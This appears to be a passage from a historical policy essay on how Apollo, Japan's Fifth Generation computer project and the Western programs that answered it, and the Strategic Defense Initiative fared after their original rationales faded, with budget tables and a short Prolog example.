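On 7 March, Nixon (1970) said in *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program* that space must become "a normal and regular part of our national life" and that its costs must find their place in "a rigorous system of national priorities". This policy, which Logsdon calls the Nixon space doctrine, ended Apollo's special standing and made NASA compete for money like any other agency. He also promised to keep exploring the Moon, but six months later NASA cancelled two more landings to save money, which left Apollo 17, in December 1972, as the last. Nixon considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well, partly because an accident might hurt him in an election year.

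Logsdon holds both Johnson and Nixon responsible. NASA's share of the budget fell by the largest percentage under Johnson, but because he put off deciding what should follow Apollo, whereas Nixon made that decision deliberately.

On 5 January 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a reusable vehicle for reaching Earth orbit. It was the only major part of the 1969 plans that he funded.

### Was Apollo ever popular?

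Apollo rarely had majority support in polls during the 1960s, although many people in the space business believe that the public loved it and that NASA's troubles began when that love faded. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, checked this belief against surveys by Gallup, Harris and news organisations. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans said the government was spending too much on space. More than half favoured paying for human trips to the Moon only in October 1965, and a majority, 53 percent, thought Apollo worth its cost only around the landing in July 1969.

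Gallup reached a similar conclusion from its own polls. The New Atlantis cautions that pollsters asked about space irregularly and changed their wording, and Launius gives a similar warning about questions on funding. The figures for any single year are therefore uncertain, but only a large and consistent error could have hidden public enthusiasm.

Public opinion also changed too little to explain the fall in NASA's budget. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut space spending and 16 percent wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, the figures were 40 and 14 percent. Over roughly the same period, NASA's budget fell about two-fifths from its peak.

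Presidents came to care more about public opposition to space spending. In 1961 Kennedy paid little attention to polls showing that most Americans opposed the cost of a Moon program. In January 1970 Nixon told Paine that the polls and the people he spoke to showed that "the mood of the people was for cuts in space". Unpopularity did not harm Apollo while a president had a foreign-policy reason to overrule public opinion. Nixon saw no such reason once the race was won.

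### Finished or abandoned?

NASA described Apollo as complete. In its 1973 budget proposal, it stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no money for the following year. Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon and bring him back within the decade, and NASA did so with five months to spare. Congress protected the Apollo budget almost entirely until then. On these facts, Apollo's funding stopped because the job was done, which places it among the planned completions.

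NASA planned ten Moon landings and made six. The Apollo 13 accident prevented one, and budget cuts eliminated three. The later missions were supposed to extend astronauts' stays and study what a lunar base would need. NASA had built the Saturn V and its launch facilities expecting to use them for many years, but two of the rockets never flew. If the government had simply finished with the Moon, it might have stopped ordering rockets, but it would have had less reason to leave finished ones on the ground, since it had already paid most of their cost.

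Each reading is right about a different part of Apollo. The landing program achieved its goal, but lunar exploration, which NASA had treated as the natural continuation, lost its place among the agency's tasks before scientists had got what they wanted from it. The political rationale had only really covered the landing, as Kennedy told Webb in 1962.

Logsdon allows that Nixon may have judged correctly what the country wanted. If most people did not want an expensive exploration program, and no strong national interest required one, then lowering NASA's ambitions to fit its budget was defensible. Logsdon objects that this never happened.

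### How NASA stayed open

NASA survived by changing its mission from the race to the Moon to routine access to Earth orbit. In March 1970, Paine described to reporters the difficulty of redirecting a $3.5 billion-a-year enterprise that had pursued a single purpose.

The Shuttle suited Nixon better than a new destination would have, because he did not want to end human spaceflight or to choose a new goal for it. George Low, Paine's deputy, argued in October 1970 that the Shuttle would keep Americans flying in space "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal".

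In October 1971, Alexander Flax, chair of a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, reported that most of the panel doubted the Shuttle could succeed without the kind of long-term national commitment that had sustained Apollo. He saw no sign of such commitment and thought fixed budgets boded badly for such a large and risky project.

NASA survived and continued its work in space, but it lost the heavy rocket and with it any means of sending people beyond Earth orbit. It closed its new electronics research center in Massachusetts and mothballed a test site in Mississippi, and NASA and its contractors laid off thousands of workers at the Florida launch site. By 1975 its budget was worth a third of what it had been in 1964.

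The Shuttle then created its own costs. It first flew in 1981, two years late. Its natural companion was a space station, which President Ronald Reagan approved in 1984 and the House kept by a single vote in 1993. Logsdon compares the two projects to mortgages that used up money NASA might have spent on exploration. After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the accident investigation board, which included Logsdon, described an agency "straining to do too much with too little".

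### Artemis and the race with China

NASA's lunar program, Artemis, dates from a directive that President Donald Trump signed in 2017. Its second mission carried a crew around the Moon in April 2026. Artemis III will test docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit in 2027, though NASA had set no firm launch date as of October 2026 (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). Artemis IV is meant to land on the Moon in 2028. NASA will choose between landers from Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin after testing them.

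China aims to land astronauts before 2030, and Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, now speaks much as Kennedy did. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026) reports his argument that this race is far closer than the one against the Soviet Union. He called the implications of losing "pretty severe" in an interview with Gohd (*'I think we will prevail'*, 2026).

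The rest of the evidence looks less like a race. China and the United States have both delayed preparatory robotic landers (Foust 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). China postponed its Chang'e-7 mission to the lunar south pole hours before launch in August, and none of the four American commercial landers planned for 2026 had flown by late October.

Money is the clearer test, because the original rationale affected the budget within a year. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and projects about $105 billion for Artemis. He writes that the United States funded Artemis "like a casual stroll turned into a jog". NASA's fiscal 2026 budget of $24.4 billion is about a third of one percent of federal spending. The White House had requested a 24 percent cut, but Congress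 rejected nearly all of it.

Rivalry with China has probably helped keep the Moon the top priority within NASA. The White House's request for fiscal 2027 would raise funding for exploration, including Artemis, by nearly 10 percent and cut science funding by 47 percent. Kennedy also put the Moon first when he told Webb that everything except the landing could wait. But he was asking Congress to increase NASA's budget at the time, whereas the 2027 request would cut it by 23 percent.

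## What became of Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programs launched to answer it?

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to develop computers that could reason. The ministry called them the fifth generation because earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense chips. Governments and companies in the United States and Europe treated the project as a threat and started programs of their own. MITI closed its project a little after the ten years were up. The project had produced working machines, but few companies wanted them. Some of the foreign programs lasted much longer than others, and Japan's progress explains little of the difference.

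### Why MITI stopped chasing IBM

Since the 1960s MITI had organised Japanese computer makers to catch up with IBM, the American company that dominated the market. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes how the first joint project aimed to match IBM's 1401, but IBM released its more advanced 360 series before the project ended in 1966. MITI began another project to match the 360, and IBM launched the 370 before that one finished.

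Japanese firms caught up in the 1970s. MITI gave them ¥70.3 billion between 1972 and 1976 to build machines compatible with IBM's, and ¥30 billion towards a joint project on dense chips from 1976 to 1980. By 1980 they led the world in making such chips.

Once Japanese firms caught up with IBM, MITI no longer had a clear role. The ministry could no longer take its targets from IBM's product list, and the firms had less need of an official to bring them together. Meanwhile, American chip makers complained that Japan's subsidies were unfair, and foreign critics accused Japan of living off other countries' research. A basic research project open to the world addressed these complaints and gave the ministry something to lead.

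The planners described their aims in similar terms. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who worked on the project. Furukawa wrote that the national computer program was to move from catching up toward "worldwide scientific contributions", with all the risks of leading. The Fifth Generation project was therefore itself a change of mission, which gave MITI a new rationale for supporting computing after the first had expired.

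### A bet on logic

MITI commissioned a study in 1979, and about a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings. They considered supercomputers and faster workstations before choosing machines that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Their proposal called for a prototype with 1,000 processors, able to make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work. Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent it researchers.

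ICOT bet on logic programming. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes out the steps that the computer must follow. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps by searching for a proof. Two lines make a complete program in Prolog, the language ICOT started with:

```
steel(hull).
rusts(X) :- steel(X).
```

The first line states that the hull is steel. The second states that anything steel rusts, with `:-` meaning "if". When a user types `rusts(hull)` to ask whether the hull rusts, the computer looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, puts "hull" in place of X, and then has to prove that the hull is steel. It finds that fact in the first line and answers yes. Each such step is one logical inference, the unit in which ICOT measured speed. If the user types `rusts(X)` instead, the computer searches for anything that rusts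 and answers "hull".

ICOT's planners expected artificial intelligence to need enormous numbers of logical inferences, and they hoped to divide them among many processors. If ten rules might answer a question, ten processors could try one each. Ordinary processors of the time made inferences slowly, so ICOT designed its own hardware around its logic programming language. The project therefore depended on logic being the right language for artificial intelligence and on special hardware staying ahead of ordinary hardware.

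The project first ran into difficulties with its language, Prolog, which had no way to coordinate many processes running at once. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed a replacement in which a process that has chosen one rule commits to it and never goes back to try the others. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but it gave up part of the appeal of logic programming, because a program that commits early can miss an answer that a full search would find. ICOT built its main language, KL1, on Ueda's design.

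### What the money bought

MITI negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. Kahaner's report gives approximate totals for each stage.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 |
| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 |
| Added year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

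Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total spending at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. MITI had planned for the companies to match its spending, which would have roughly doubled that sum, but they contributed only staff, whose costs the government covered.

The Fifth Generation project was smaller than its reputation abroad suggested. It cost the Japanese government about ¥5 billion a year, compared with about ¥14 billion a year for the IBM-compatible machines of the 1970s and at least ¥6 billion a year for the chip project. Western governments were reacting to a long-range research project that received less public money each year than the commercial projects that had made Japanese firms competitive.

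ICOT used the money to build a personal workstation for logic programming, with an operating system written entirely in a version of Prolog. It then built parallel machines and software for proving theorems, designing chips, analysing genetic data and reasoning about legal cases. At the closing conference in June 1992, its three largest machines had 256 processors each, about a quarter as many as planned.

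### How ordinary computers caught up

Commercial processors improved quickly during the 1980s because their makers sold enough of them to keep paying for new designs. Ray cites Sun Microsystems, an American workstation company that took advantage of a new, simpler style of processor. ICOT made its machines in small batches for its own researchers, so it had no sales to pay for improvements at a similar pace.

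ICOT was also slow to change its plan. In March 1992 the journal *Nature* pointed out that other approaches to parallel computing had looked more promising by the mid-1980s, including neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. But MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a 1,000-processor machine, and *Nature* concluded that MITI had to continue. The definite target probably helped MITI win its budget each year, but it also committed the ministry to a design that researchers had chosen in 1981.

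The best evidence that special hardware had lost comes from ICOT's last years. When it released its software for free, hardly anyone outside the project could use it properly, because the large programs ran only on ICOT's machines. A version for computers running Unix, the operating system common on commercial workstations, was good enough for learning KL1 but too limited for serious work. MITI therefore paid for a follow-on project in fiscal 1993 and 1994, ICOT's final two years, to move KL1 and its operating system onto Unix machines, the kind of computer ICOT had set out to replace.

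The Fifth Generation follow-on ended in March 1995, bringing total spending to a little under ¥57 billion. By then MITI had a new ten-year program, Real World Computing. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (Hwang 1992), a Korean assessment of the Fifth Generation project, reports that the committee to establish the new program first met on 19 May 1992, two weeks before ICOT's closing conference. MITI seems to have learned from ICOT's rigidity. Researchers in the new program would try several methods and choose among them at a midpoint review, and they had no plans to build a prototype. MITI expected to pay about 90 percent of the cost. ICOT closed, but the ministry kept funding long-range computer research with different aims.

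### Was it a failure?

The project missed its own hardware target and produced little that industry wanted. NEC, one of the eight participating companies, kept its logo off the equipment it showed at the 1992 conference to avoid being publicly associated with the project. NEC did sell an air-crew management system that came out of the early research, but the system used conventional technology.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that commercial results were never the goal. In their view, MITI wanted basic research that would benefit the international community, and it got that. They add that the research continued after public funding stopped. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, had defended the project on similar grounds years earlier, telling the magazine Creative Computing (1984) that individual companies could take care of short-term benefits. This suggests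 that officials did not simply invent the defence afterwards.

But the planners had also promised "thinking" computers that would speed up software development and make office workers more productive. Ray blames the early publicity for expectations that no research project could have met. It is fair to judge ICOT as basic research, as long as its advocates accept that MITI promoted it partly for these practical benefits.

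The strongest part of the project's defence is the researchers it trained. In its first ten years 184 researchers, all under 35, worked at ICOT's central laboratory. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, argue that a temporary institute with borrowed staff suited Japan, where researchers rarely changed employers. They consider the spread of knowledge the project's most important result, but doubt that the project can serve as a model for others. The head count also doesn't show what the researchers did later.

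The project had a lasting academic reputation among specialists. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993) contains personal assessments by nine researchers and runs to nearly sixty pages in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. All nine worked on logic programming, so their interest is weak evidence of the project's value to anyone else.

### Four replies

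The project drew intense Western interest from the start. MITI presented its plan at an international conference in October 1981, and about twenty national programs followed, by a count that Ray cites. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book calling the project a "computer challenge to the world". Garvey (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan’s Fifth Generation*, argues that American experts presented the project as a threat to the US economy, although it had no plans for commercial products, and that policymakers believed them.

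In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Strategic Computing, a ten-year program to develop chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence together. Donahue describes it in *The Next Generation Computer* as the American counterpart to Japan's project. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts its cost at about $1 billion and concludes that it produced useful technology but never achieved machine intelligence. In the late 1980s DARPA sharply cut its artificial intelligence work and put more emphasis on fast parallel computers. Congress passed a separate law in 1991 to support high-performance computing.

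The Japanese project may have been more of an opportunity for the American programs than their cause. Ray observes that fear of Japan was too weak to overcome American resistance to central planning, but it helped existing agencies get larger budgets from Congress. That gave Strategic Computing a constituency that did not depend on Japan.

American companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium, in 1982 and funded it themselves. Its laboratory in Austin, Texas, began work in 1984. Competitors in the United States had rarely done research together because of antitrust law, and Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to protect such ventures. MCC had no fixed term. When its members grew impatient in the late 1980s, it reorganised to deliver results sooner, and Ray credits it with far more flexibility than ICOT. Its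 members voted to dissolve it in 2000, but the Act is still in force.

**Alvey.** In October 1981 the British Department of Industry sent a delegation to Tokyo to seek joint ventures. MITI officials had little interest in these but wanted British academics to join their research. Ringrose (1994), who interviewed many of the officials involved, reports in *The Bureaucratic Imperative* that the delegation came home alarmed and convinced that Britain needed its own program. Margaret Thatcher's government opposed subsidies to industry, so civil servants designed a program that ministers could accept. The state would pay half the cost of research too early to lead directly to a product, provided companies did it jointly with each other or with universities.

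Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 with a five-year budget of £350 million, including £200 million from the government. It supported about 200 projects. The official evaluation in 1991 found that it had built lasting links between firms and universities, but that British companies had lost market share while it ran. Brian Oakley, who directed the program until 1987, reached a similar judgement in *Look Back in Alvey*, crediting it with creating a pool of highly skilled technologists.

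The European Community approved its own program, ESPRIT, in February 1984 after negotiating the design with Europe's twelve largest information technology firms. In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) puts the member states' contribution at about £450 million for the first five years, with participants paying an equal share. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European companies and universities previously had almost no contact across borders, and he considers the change in how Europe organised research to be the Japanese project's main effect abroad. He was writing for ICOT's own final evaluation, but Ray, who had no such connection, also describes a dramatic expansion of joint European research after 1984.

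### Did the replies fade with the threat?

The histories of the foreign programs do not fit the timing expected if they had depended on fear of the Fifth Generation. In that case, they should have weakened after June 1992, when ICOT publicly demonstrated machines with a quarter of the promised processors.

| Program | Dates | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Ended with its ten-year term, after DARPA had shifted its priorities |
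| MCC | 1982–2000 | Paid by member companies | Moved to shorter-term research, then dissolved |
| Alvey | 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £200 million from government | Ministers refused a full successor |
| ESPRIT | 1984–1998 | About ECU 4.7 billion over its first ten years | Renewed several times, then merged into a wider program |

Years before the 1992 conference, DARPA cut its funding for artificial intelligence and British ministers turned down a successor to the Alvey program. MCC stayed open for eight years after the conference. Fear of Japanese industry was still strong when the first cuts came. In 1987 the Pentagon and fourteen American chip makers started another consortium, Sematech, because Japanese firms were winning the market for memory chips.

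ICOT's shortfall did not clearly end the race, as a Moon landing would have, and foreign governments could always point to the next Japanese project as a reason to keep competing. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey 2020) describes a contest that lasted more than a decade, longer than ICOT's original term.

Four programs are too few to prove a rule, and each had purposes besides answering Japan. They suggest, though, that citing a rival, as governments now cite China when they buy public computing power, helps a program win its first budget more than it affects how long the money lasts. After that, domestic arrangements seem to have mattered more. Alvey and ESPRIT allow a close comparison because they had nearly the same purpose and many of the same participants. Within four months of each other in 1988, Alvey was left without a successor and ESPRIT was renewed.

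### Why ESPRIT continued and Alvey did not

Alvey's supporters began working on a successor early. In late 1986 a committee of officials, industrialists and academics known as IT86 proposed a new five-year program. The government would have paid about a quarter of the $700 million for applications and more than half of the $800 million for research, a total of at least $575 million (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). Ministers took more than a year to answer. A general election in June 1987 brought a new team to the Department of Trade and Industry, and in November a junior minister told Parliament that the department was still considering the report (Hansard, 1987). Meanwhile GEC, one of the largest participants, gave up several of its Alvey chip projects because it did not know what would follow. Keliher records warnings that research teams were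 already breaking up.

In January 1988 the new trade and industry secretary, Lord Young, rejected the proposal. He offered £29 million over three years, and the Science and Engineering Research Council added £55 million. Three months later the European Community approved the second phase of ESPRIT with ECU 1.6 billion, or about £1.06 billion, more than twice its contribution to the first.

A Treasury accounting rule made ESPRIT and Alvey compete for the same budget. When European research spending rose above its 1984 level, the Treasury took Britain's share of the increase out of the national research budget of the department responsible. ESPRIT's second phase would cost the Department of Trade and Industry about £200 million. A full successor to Alvey would have added a second large bill for similar research, and ministers had other technologies to support. Alastair Macdonald, a senior official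 in the department, later told Ringrose that the ministers' thinking was that "IT has had its turn".

Young's department still gave competition with Japan as a reason for the decision. In 1988 it told a parliamentary committee that European firms needed to collaborate to match the efforts of their American and Japanese competitors. The political rationale for Alvey remained, but ministers had concluded that a European program served it better than a national one.

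Alvey and ESPRIT also had different renewal procedures. Alvey had a five-year term, and ministers could end it by letting the term expire. Other officials resented its temporary directorate, which was drawn from industry and three parts of government. ESPRIT's sponsor was the European Commission, the Community's permanent executive body, which had a continuing interest in proposing the next phase.

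Renewing ESPRIT was difficult because its second phase depended on the wider Framework Programme, which needed the agreement of all twelve governments. Britain blocked it from December 1986, largely because Thatcher wanted to restrain Community spending, especially on farm subsidies. West Germany also opposed it at first but gave way in 1987, leaving Britain alone. In July Britain accepted a budget of about ECU 5.2 billion. Its resistance had reduced ESPRIT's budget and left many research teams idle for a year, but refusing altogether would have meant an open and continuing dispute with eleven other governments, whereas refusing Alvey's successor disappointed mainly British researchers and firms.

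Those firms had less reason to fight because they could apply to Brussels instead. By Keliher's count, British organisations took part in 67 of the first 106 ESPRIT projects, and no other country's organisations took part in more. Ray found that ESPRIT had the same weakness as Alvey, research too far from the market for companies to turn readily into products, so better results do not explain ESPRIT's advantage.

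Ringrose's explanation emphasises civil servants, who moved towards ESPRIT as it became the surest source of budgets and promotions. She set out to test a theory about bureaucratic competition, so her account may give officials too much weight. The Treasury rule and Young's decisions are documented, however, and would have pushed money towards Europe even if no official's career had been at stake.

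ESPRIT continued under its own name until 1998, when the Commission merged it into a broader information technology program. Every European Framework Programme since then has funded such research, including the current one, Horizon Europe, which runs until 2027.

Part of Alvey also survived. Its directorate became the Information Engineering Directorate, a regular part of Young's department responsible for ESPRIT and the small national program. Officials there now checked which projects the Commission was likely to fund and spent the national money on work that ESPRIT left out. A few years earlier, the same directorate had tried to use ESPRIT to fill the gaps in Alvey.

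## How did the Strategic Defense Initiative survive the end of the Cold War?

Britain let Alvey expire while similar research continued under ESPRIT, but the US Defense Department kept the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) organisation and changed its purpose. SDI began in 1983 as an attempt to make Soviet nuclear missiles useless. More than three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved, SDI's direct successor, the Missile Defense Agency, asked Congress for $10.2 billion for fiscal 2026 (Military Times, 2025). Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than twice what SDI received in its highest-funded year.

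### Reagan's goal and the money for it

President Ronald Reagan announced the program in a televised address on 23 March 1983. He imagined a defence that could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our soil", so that Americans would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* describes the passage as a late addition to an otherwise routine defence speech.

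In April 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to do the research, so that a president could decide in the early 1990s whether to build a defence. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, the new organization took over most of the Army's advanced missile-defence work, much of the Pentagon's research on lasers and particle beams, and part of an Air Force space-surveillance program.

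The United States had already built one missile defence and closed it. In 1967 the Johnson administration planned 17 sites to protect cities from a possible Chinese attack. Two years later Nixon reassigned the same radars and interceptors to guard American missile silos and renamed the system from Sentinel to Safeguard. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 then limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one. The American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975. The Pentagon shut it down four months later, having concluded that it cost too much to justify against new Soviet missiles that carried several warheads each.

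The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists what presidents requested for SDI and its successors and what Congress appropriated, in billions of dollars not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
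| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 1995 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1996 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 1997 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 1998 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 1999 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 2001 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2002 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 2003 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 2004 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Every year up to 1993, Congress gave SDI less than Reagan and then George H. W. Bush requested. GAO put the average shortfall at 29 percent and blamed both administrations for planning around money they were unlikely to get. Managers started more projects than they could finish, and cancelled Starlab, an experiment in tracking targets and aiming beam weapons, after spending $600 million on it. But SDI's appropriation nearly tripled between 1985 and 1992, so Congress was slowing its growth rather than trying to end the program.

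### The physicists' objection

A long-range missile is easiest to destroy in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning, because it is a single bright target with all its warheads still on board. Afterwards it releases the warheads, often among decoys, and the defender has to tell them apart in space. Stopping a massive attack therefore meant hitting missiles soon after launch, from thousands of kilometres away. SDI's planners hoped to do this with directed-energy weapons such as lasers and particle beams, which travel at or near the speed of light.

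The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, formed a study group to assess directed energy weapons, with some members from military and nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis et al., 1987), the group estimated that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, had reached about 10 kilojoules in a single pulse, but a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. Researchers had demonstrated an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but nobody had shown that it could become a useful weapon.

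The group expected that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about such weapons. That meant 1997 at the earliest, several years later than SDI's schedule allowed. The group also noted that adding decoys or attacking the weapons in orbit might cost the Soviets less than building the weapons would cost the Americans.

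The society later admitted that it had understated the power of chemical lasers. One had already exceeded a megawatt, so the gap for chemical lasers was a factor of about ten, not a hundred. Even without the error, the report could not have settled SDI's future, because it did not assess kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. SDI's managers had shifted their emphasis to these weapons while the physicists were still at work. Congress raised the program's budget in each of the next three years.

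### A smaller goal, then a different enemy

In December 1986 Reagan approved the outline of a first system, called Phase I. It would disrupt a Soviet first strike and complicate Soviet planning, which would strengthen deterrence but not replace it. The White House also valued SDI as a way to get the Soviet government to negotiate cuts in its missiles. The estimated cost of Phase I fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989, as managers redesigned the parts, planned to buy fewer of them and changed their cost models. In 1990 they adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and strike a missile on its own.

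SDI's officials also began looking beyond the Soviet threat before it disappeared. Bush ordered a review when he took office in 1989. Its leader, the former arms negotiator Henry Cooper, recommended paying more attention to the spread of missiles to other countries, and soon afterwards became SDI's director. In January 1991 Bush gave the program a new mission, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), which was to stop accidental or unauthorised launches and small deliberate attacks from any source. When the Soviet Union dissolved eleven months later, SDI already had a mission that did not depend on it.

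The Missile Defense Act of December 1991 turned part of GPALS into law. GAO describes it as the first agreement between Congress and the executive branch to prepare to deploy a missile defense. It called for early fielding of theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, and for one site to protect the United States from a limited attack. Congress excluded Brilliant Pebbles from the planned deployment but kept funding research on it.

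On 13 May 1993 President Bill Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, declared "the end of the Star Wars era", using the program's popular nickname. He renamed the organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and made theater defense its top priority. Its director, who had reported directly to the defense secretary, now reported to an under secretary. Aspin requested $3.8 billion for fiscal 1994, compared with the $6.4 billion the Bush administration had planned, and Congress granted $2.8 billion. The program's annual funding fell by about a third between 1992 and 1994.

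According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star Wars'*, the new organisation bore "a striking resemblance" to what SDI had already become. Critics in the Federation of American Scientists' *Star Wars After 10 Years* (1993) counted four versions of the program and objected that fear of hostile regional powers had replaced fear of the Soviet Union.

### Deployment becomes the law

Congressional Republicans also wanted a national defence, and in 1996 they proposed the Defend America Act, which would have required one. Clinton opposed it as too expensive, citing a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate. Spring (1996) attacked that estimate in *The CBO Estimate On Missile Defense*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The bill failed.

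Three years later Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act by large majorities, including 97 to 3 in the Senate, and Clinton signed it. The Act made it US policy to deploy a defence of American territory against limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible". It left funding to the annual spending bills and set no date, so Clinton could put off deployment in September 2000 on the grounds that the technology was not ready. Cost had also become an issue. The Pentagon had publicised a figure of $12.7 billion for 1999 to 2005, but *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reports that official estimates released in April 2000 were about three to five times as high.

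President George W. Bush wanted to go further than the ABM Treaty allowed. He requested $8.3 billion for missile defense in fiscal 2002, nearly double the previous request. In December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left the following June. In January 2002 his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, renamed the organisation the Missile Defense Agency. Bush ordered it to begin deploying interceptors by the end of 2004 against missiles that Iran, Iraq or North Korea might build. According to CBO (2004), the system would strike long-range missiles in midcourse, after their engines had burned out.

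### What ended and what lasted

SDI's original goal ended first, and after 1991 no administration before 2025 planned to stop a full Russian attack. By 1993 SDI had spent $5.2 billion on directed-energy weapons, which did not reach deployment, and $1.9 billion on two designs for space-based interceptors. Together these made up almost a quarter of its total spending. Defense Secretary Les Aspin reduced Brilliant Pebbles to basic research, and his first budget cut funding for space-based interceptors from $335 million to $73 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*. The Pentagon passed one large laser project to the Army, which planned to spend nothing on it. The X-ray laser needed underground nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992.

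The work that survived was mostly the least exotic part of the program. GAO gives "Ground-Based Interceptor" as the new name of an SDI project to hit warheads outside the atmosphere, and the Pentagon deployed interceptors of that name in Alaska in 2004. Two theater projects from the 1993 plan, an improved Patriot missile and the longer-range system now called THAAD, also entered service.

The organisation continued through both name changes. Under Lewis's rules for counting agencies, it would be a survivor because it never left the Defense Department. Its appropriations reached $9.4 billion in 2007 and fell by more than 20 percent by 2017, according to *MDA and the Color of Money*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Even so, the $8.3 billion that Congress provided in 2016 was more than SDI received in any year, after adjusting for inflation.

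### Why Congress kept paying

The program survived because a new threat replaced the Soviet one. Under GPALS, that threat was a limited strike from any source, including a Russian officer acting without orders or a state that did not yet have a missile, so no single event could remove it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq ended the threat from one of the three countries in Bush's deployment order, but the agency's appropriation rose from $7.4 billion that year to $9.0 billion in 2005.

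The Republican Party was the program's most important defender in the 1990s. The table shows appropriations falling below the request every year until fiscal 1995. Republicans then took control of both houses of Congress, and for fiscal 1996 to 1998 they gave the organisation $10.9 billion, where Clinton had requested $8.3 billion. Congress rarely forced a president to accept more money than he wanted for the other programs in this history. NASA's supporters in Congress, for example, could at best protect Apollo from cuts.

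Contractors also had a stake in the program, though their influence is harder to trace. The Pentagon's 1993 review of its forces reduced national missile defence to a program of technological readiness. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, one of the program's stated purposes was to preserve the industrial base, meaning the companies and skills needed to build a system quickly if a serious threat appeared. The government was therefore paying partly to keep its suppliers, but this does not show that their lobbying changed any votes. The jump in 1996 followed the election closely enough to need no other explanation.

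The 1999 Act probably mattered less than its sweeping language suggests. Appropriations had recovered before Congress passed it, and Clinton put off deployment after signing it. The largest increase, from $4.8 billion to $7.8 billion, came in Bush's first budget. The Act did make the program harder to cancel, because opponents then had to argue against a declared national policy that almost every senator had voted for.

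### Did the threat really grow?

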